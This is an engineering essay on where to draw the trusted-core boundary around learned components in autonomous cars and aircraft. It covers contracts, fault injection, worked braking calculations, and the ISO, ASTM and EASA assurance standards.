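The car hits an obstacle if the brakes don't work, if the command to brake comes too late, or if the motor keeps pushing. Each of these has further causes. For example, the command comes too late if the switching rule receives a wrong speed or distance, if another program delays the rule, or if the road is more slippery than the rule allows for. The trace also has to cover every way of commanding the motor. If remote staff can move the car with commands that bypass the switching rule, the staff and their software go on the list.

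The list will be long, but some items may be unnecessary. To find them, the designer starts by trusting everything on the list and then considers one item at a time. The designer strikes an item off if the property would hold even when that item misbehaves in any way the fault model allows.

This takes n checks for n items, although there are 2ⁿ possible sets. With 20 items, that is 20 checks instead of about a million. The remaining set is always a trusted core as defined at the start, because an item that was necessary when the designer trusted a longer list is still necessary when the list is shorter.

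The order of the checks can change the result. Suppose the car brakes when either the learned perception or the lidar check reports an obstacle. The designer can strike off either one, but then the other has to stay. Designers should therefore begin with the items they have the least evidence for.

### Finding outputs that something else can check

The command sent to a car is a convenient place for the boundary because it may contain only three numbers, for steering, throttle and brakes, while one colour image from a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel camera contains about 6.2 million. But those three numbers aren't enough to tell whether the car is about to hit a wall. The check also needs the car's speed and its distance to the wall, so whatever supplies them must be part of the trusted core.

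The same choice arises when a language model advises the operators of an industrial plant. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) recommend checking the proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty flow measurement. In their framework, a proposal that fails any required check is ineligible. Waiting, verifying a measurement and asking a person count as valid actions, so a model that lacks good evidence can still give an acceptable answer.

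A model's confidence in its own output can't serve as the check on that output. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and that its self-assessment has the same blind spots as its answers. In their company's system, learned models propose actions, a rules engine compares each consequential action with fixed limits, and a validated physical model makes the decision.

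### Writing down the assumptions

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a contract for each component, which lists what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what its outputs should then satisfy. The contract must also define what the outputs mean, including their units, coordinate system and how long they stay valid. A perception system needs a way to report "unknown", because otherwise the next component may treat a guess as a fact.

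Contracts are useful because designers can compare them. Every assumption in one contract must either follow from another component's contract or appear on the list of assumptions about the world. Suppose the perception team promises distances within 10% of the true value, but the switching rule's designers assumed errors of at most 5% and raised the threshold from 29.1 metres to 30.5 to allow for them. When the reported distance is 30.5 metres, the obstacle may be only 27.8 metres away, in which case the car hits it at about 4 m/s even though both teams have met their own specifications.

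### Injecting faults and repeating the analysis

Designers test the boundary by making the parts outside it misbehave. They could replace the planner with a program that always accelerates towards obstacles, delete obstacles from the learned perception's output, or freeze that output. They should also try faults that the fault model rules out, such as a program that uses up the processor's time, to check whether the separation works. Chen and colleagues' drone crashed in such a test.

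One collision shows that something is wrong with the boundary or the core, but a series of runs without collisions proves much less. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends testing close to the limits, such as just before the switching rule should act. These tests can also help designers set a threshold, but a threshold based on tests has no formal guarantee.

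A change outside the core can invalidate an assumption inside it. The table gives examples for a car with the lidar check in its core.

| Change | What the designer has to check again |
|---|---|
| The developers retrain the planner | No proofs, but the fault tests are worth repeating |
| A new lidar has fewer lasers | Which obstacles the check detects, and the speed limit that follows |
| A larger network runs on the same computer | Whether the check and the switching rule still run on time |
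| The service expands to a foggier city | The assumptions about weather |
| The car carries heavier loads | The braking rate |

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe the same problem in telephone networks, where several automatic controllers share equipment. One controller might move traffic to a server on the assumption that it will stay on, and another might then switch it off to save energy, even though each decision is reasonable by itself. They propose recording the assumptions behind every decision and monitoring whether they still hold. They present an initial design and leave testing it experimentally to future work.

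### Four cores for one car

The designer of the example car could choose among four cores.

| Core | What the designer must prove | What the designer must assume | Faults it tolerates | Performance it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rule, fallback and learned perception | The rule and the fallback are correct | Perception misses no obstacle, and its distance errors have a known limit | Any command from the planner | Little: the car can still travel at 15 m/s |
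| Switching rule, fallback and lidar check | The same, and that the check detects every obstacle of the required height | The air is clear, and obstacles reflect the lidar's beams | Any command from the planner and any error in learned perception | The car must slow to 12.3 m/s and stops for some harmless objects |
| Speed limiter | The car never exceeds 5 m/s | The speed sensors are right | Any error in planning or perception, but only for this weaker property | The car can travel at only 4 m/s |
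| Learned monitor and fallback | A rejection always stops the car in time | The monitor misses dangerous plans as rarely in use as in tests | Dangerous plans that the monitor recognises | False alarms cause needless stops |

All four also assume that the brakes work, and all except the speed limiter assume a braking rate.

**Learned perception in the core** reduces performance the least but requires the evidence that is hardest to produce. Engineers normally measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have exercised. Coverage is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage.

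**The lidar check** replaces this evidence with a proof about which obstacles the check detects. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, an obstacle 0.75 metres tall left a stopping distance of about 21 metres. At 15 m/s, the example car needs 29.1 metres, so it has to slow down. Its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/12 ≤ 21.1,

which gives about 12.3 m/s. A 10-kilometre trip then takes 13.6 minutes instead of 11.1. If haze cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres, the limit falls to about 7.5 m/s, even without a margin for measurement errors.

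**The speed limiter** doesn't need to detect obstacles. But the car may gain 1 m/s during the half-second delay, so the limiter has to act at 4 m/s to guarantee a maximum of 5 m/s. It also has to control the brakes, because a car can gain speed downhill with the throttle closed. At 4 m/s, the 10-kilometre trip takes about 42 minutes. The car can still hit a wall, but at no more than 5 m/s, with at most a ninth of the energy it would have at 15 m/s.

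The learned monitor might recognise dangers that the other three checks would miss, such as the empty lane beside a school bus, but the only evidence that it works comes from tests.

For the stated property, the lidar check is the best choice in clear air, because engineers can prove how it behaves and the loss of speed is moderate. In dense fog, its guarantee doesn't apply at any speed, so the car should stop or rely on the speed limiter's weaker guarantee. The learned monitor can also run outside the core. If it can only add braking, its missed alarms can't make the car hit an obstacle that the lidar check would have caught. Its false alarms could still cause rear-end collisions, so preventing those is a separate property with its own core.

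### Should the core be as small as possible?

Security engineers have favoured small cores since Anderson's reference monitor, for two main reasons.

The first reason to keep the trusted core small is that a smaller core is easier to verify. This reason is weakening because AI can now write many of the proofs, as it did for Kaashoek and Zeldovich's operating system. But people still have to decide whether a specification expresses what they want, and a larger core usually has a longer specification.

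The second reason is that changes outside the core need no new proof. This matters a lot for learned components, which developers retrain often. If a company updates its planner every two weeks and the planner is inside the core, the company needs new evidence 26 times a year. It can avoid this by keeping the planner outside a core that tolerates any command, as long as no update breaks an assumption in the proof, such as the top speed that Nesti and colleagues assumed for their rover's network.

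However, a very small core may be too conservative. The speed limiter is the smallest core in the table, but few people would use a taxi limited to 4 m/s. People may also turn off a safeguard that intervenes too often, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking.

Putting the trusted core outside the learned component doesn't always reduce performance. Grosvenor and colleagues compared five methods for judging whether objects in orbit might collide. The best method combined a learned model with validated physics and scored higher than language models trained for the task. But this was a company's test of its own design, and it measured prediction accuracy, not the effects of needless interventions.

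A more serious objection is that a designer can shrink the core's software by moving the risk into assumptions. ADMITBench keeps its general checking software separate from four files that describe a particular plant's equipment, hazards and procedures. The software can stay the same from plant to plant, but its verdicts depend on the accuracy of those files, which contain engineers' judgements and need review.

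A simple calculation shows how a larger core can be safer. Suppose the core has several members, and qᵢ is the probability that member i is wrong. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ,

whether or not their errors are independent. Imagine a switching rule that is wrong with probability 1 in a million and that assumes a dry road, which is false 1% of the time. The sum is about 0.01. Now suppose the designer replaces the assumption with a program that estimates the road's grip. The program has a dangerous fault with probability 0.0001, and its sensor misleads it with probability 0.001. The core now contains more software, but the sum has fallen to about 0.0011, roughly a ninth of its previous value.

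Keeping the trusted core small is good advice only when its size includes its assumptions and the cores being compared guarantee the same property. Designers should first look for cores that guarantee the property they need, with good evidence for every member and acceptable performance. If several qualify, the smallest is usually the best choice because its evidence will be the easiest to keep up to date.

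### The rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, gives each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. Requirements below level A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

The 2018 edition lets designers split one requirement between two redundant parts. They can replace a level D requirement with one at C and one at A, with two at B, or with one at D and one at QM. Each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent.

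If avoiding obstacles is a level D requirement, the designer can assign the full requirement to the lidar check in the trusted core, and learned perception then needs only ordinary quality management. The designer could not split the requirement between two outputs of one neural network, because a fault in their shared encoder could disable both.

When software with different levels shares a computer, the standard also requires freedom from interference, meaning a failure in one part must not cause another to violate a safety requirement. Designers have to consider interference through memory, timing and the exchange of data. The drone that crashed because a program saturated its memory connection lacked freedom from timing interference. Independence is a stronger requirement because it also rules out common-cause failures.

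ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a network misses a truck without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI systems, the data used to train and test them, the argument that they are safe, and monitoring after release. Designers who follow these documents still have to choose where the boundary goes and justify it.

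### The rules for aircraft

The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance in aircraft, describes an architecture close to simplex. It has a "complex function" (which may be a learned controller), a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Most of the evidence has to come from the last three, so the complex function can stay outside the trusted core. An aviation authority still has to accept the standard as a way of meeting its own rules.

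The European regulator, EASA, has been more cautious about learned parts. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, report that EASA will initially reject any learned component that contains items at level A or B. It also won't lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system. This policy seems to leave open how far an independent monitor could justify a lower level when the level is first assigned.

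EASA also requires an analysis of the effects whenever the computer that runs a network changes, because an earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its policy on AI tools in engineering and maintenance organisations. A tool may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, a principle similar to Sha's order check.

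The FAA, the American regulator, began with individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion, the company and the regulator could work out what evidence to require without much risk. However, the case provides little guidance for a network that flies the aircraft.

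Much of the European framework was still in draft in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, setting general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

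The proposal refers to ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing jointly. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, after extensive comments from industry. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

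In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next guidance on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In the systems covered by the earlier guidance, a pilot or controller can often catch the software's mistakes and so forms part of the trusted core. If nobody is present, the designer has to assign that job to another part of the system and find evidence that this part can do it.
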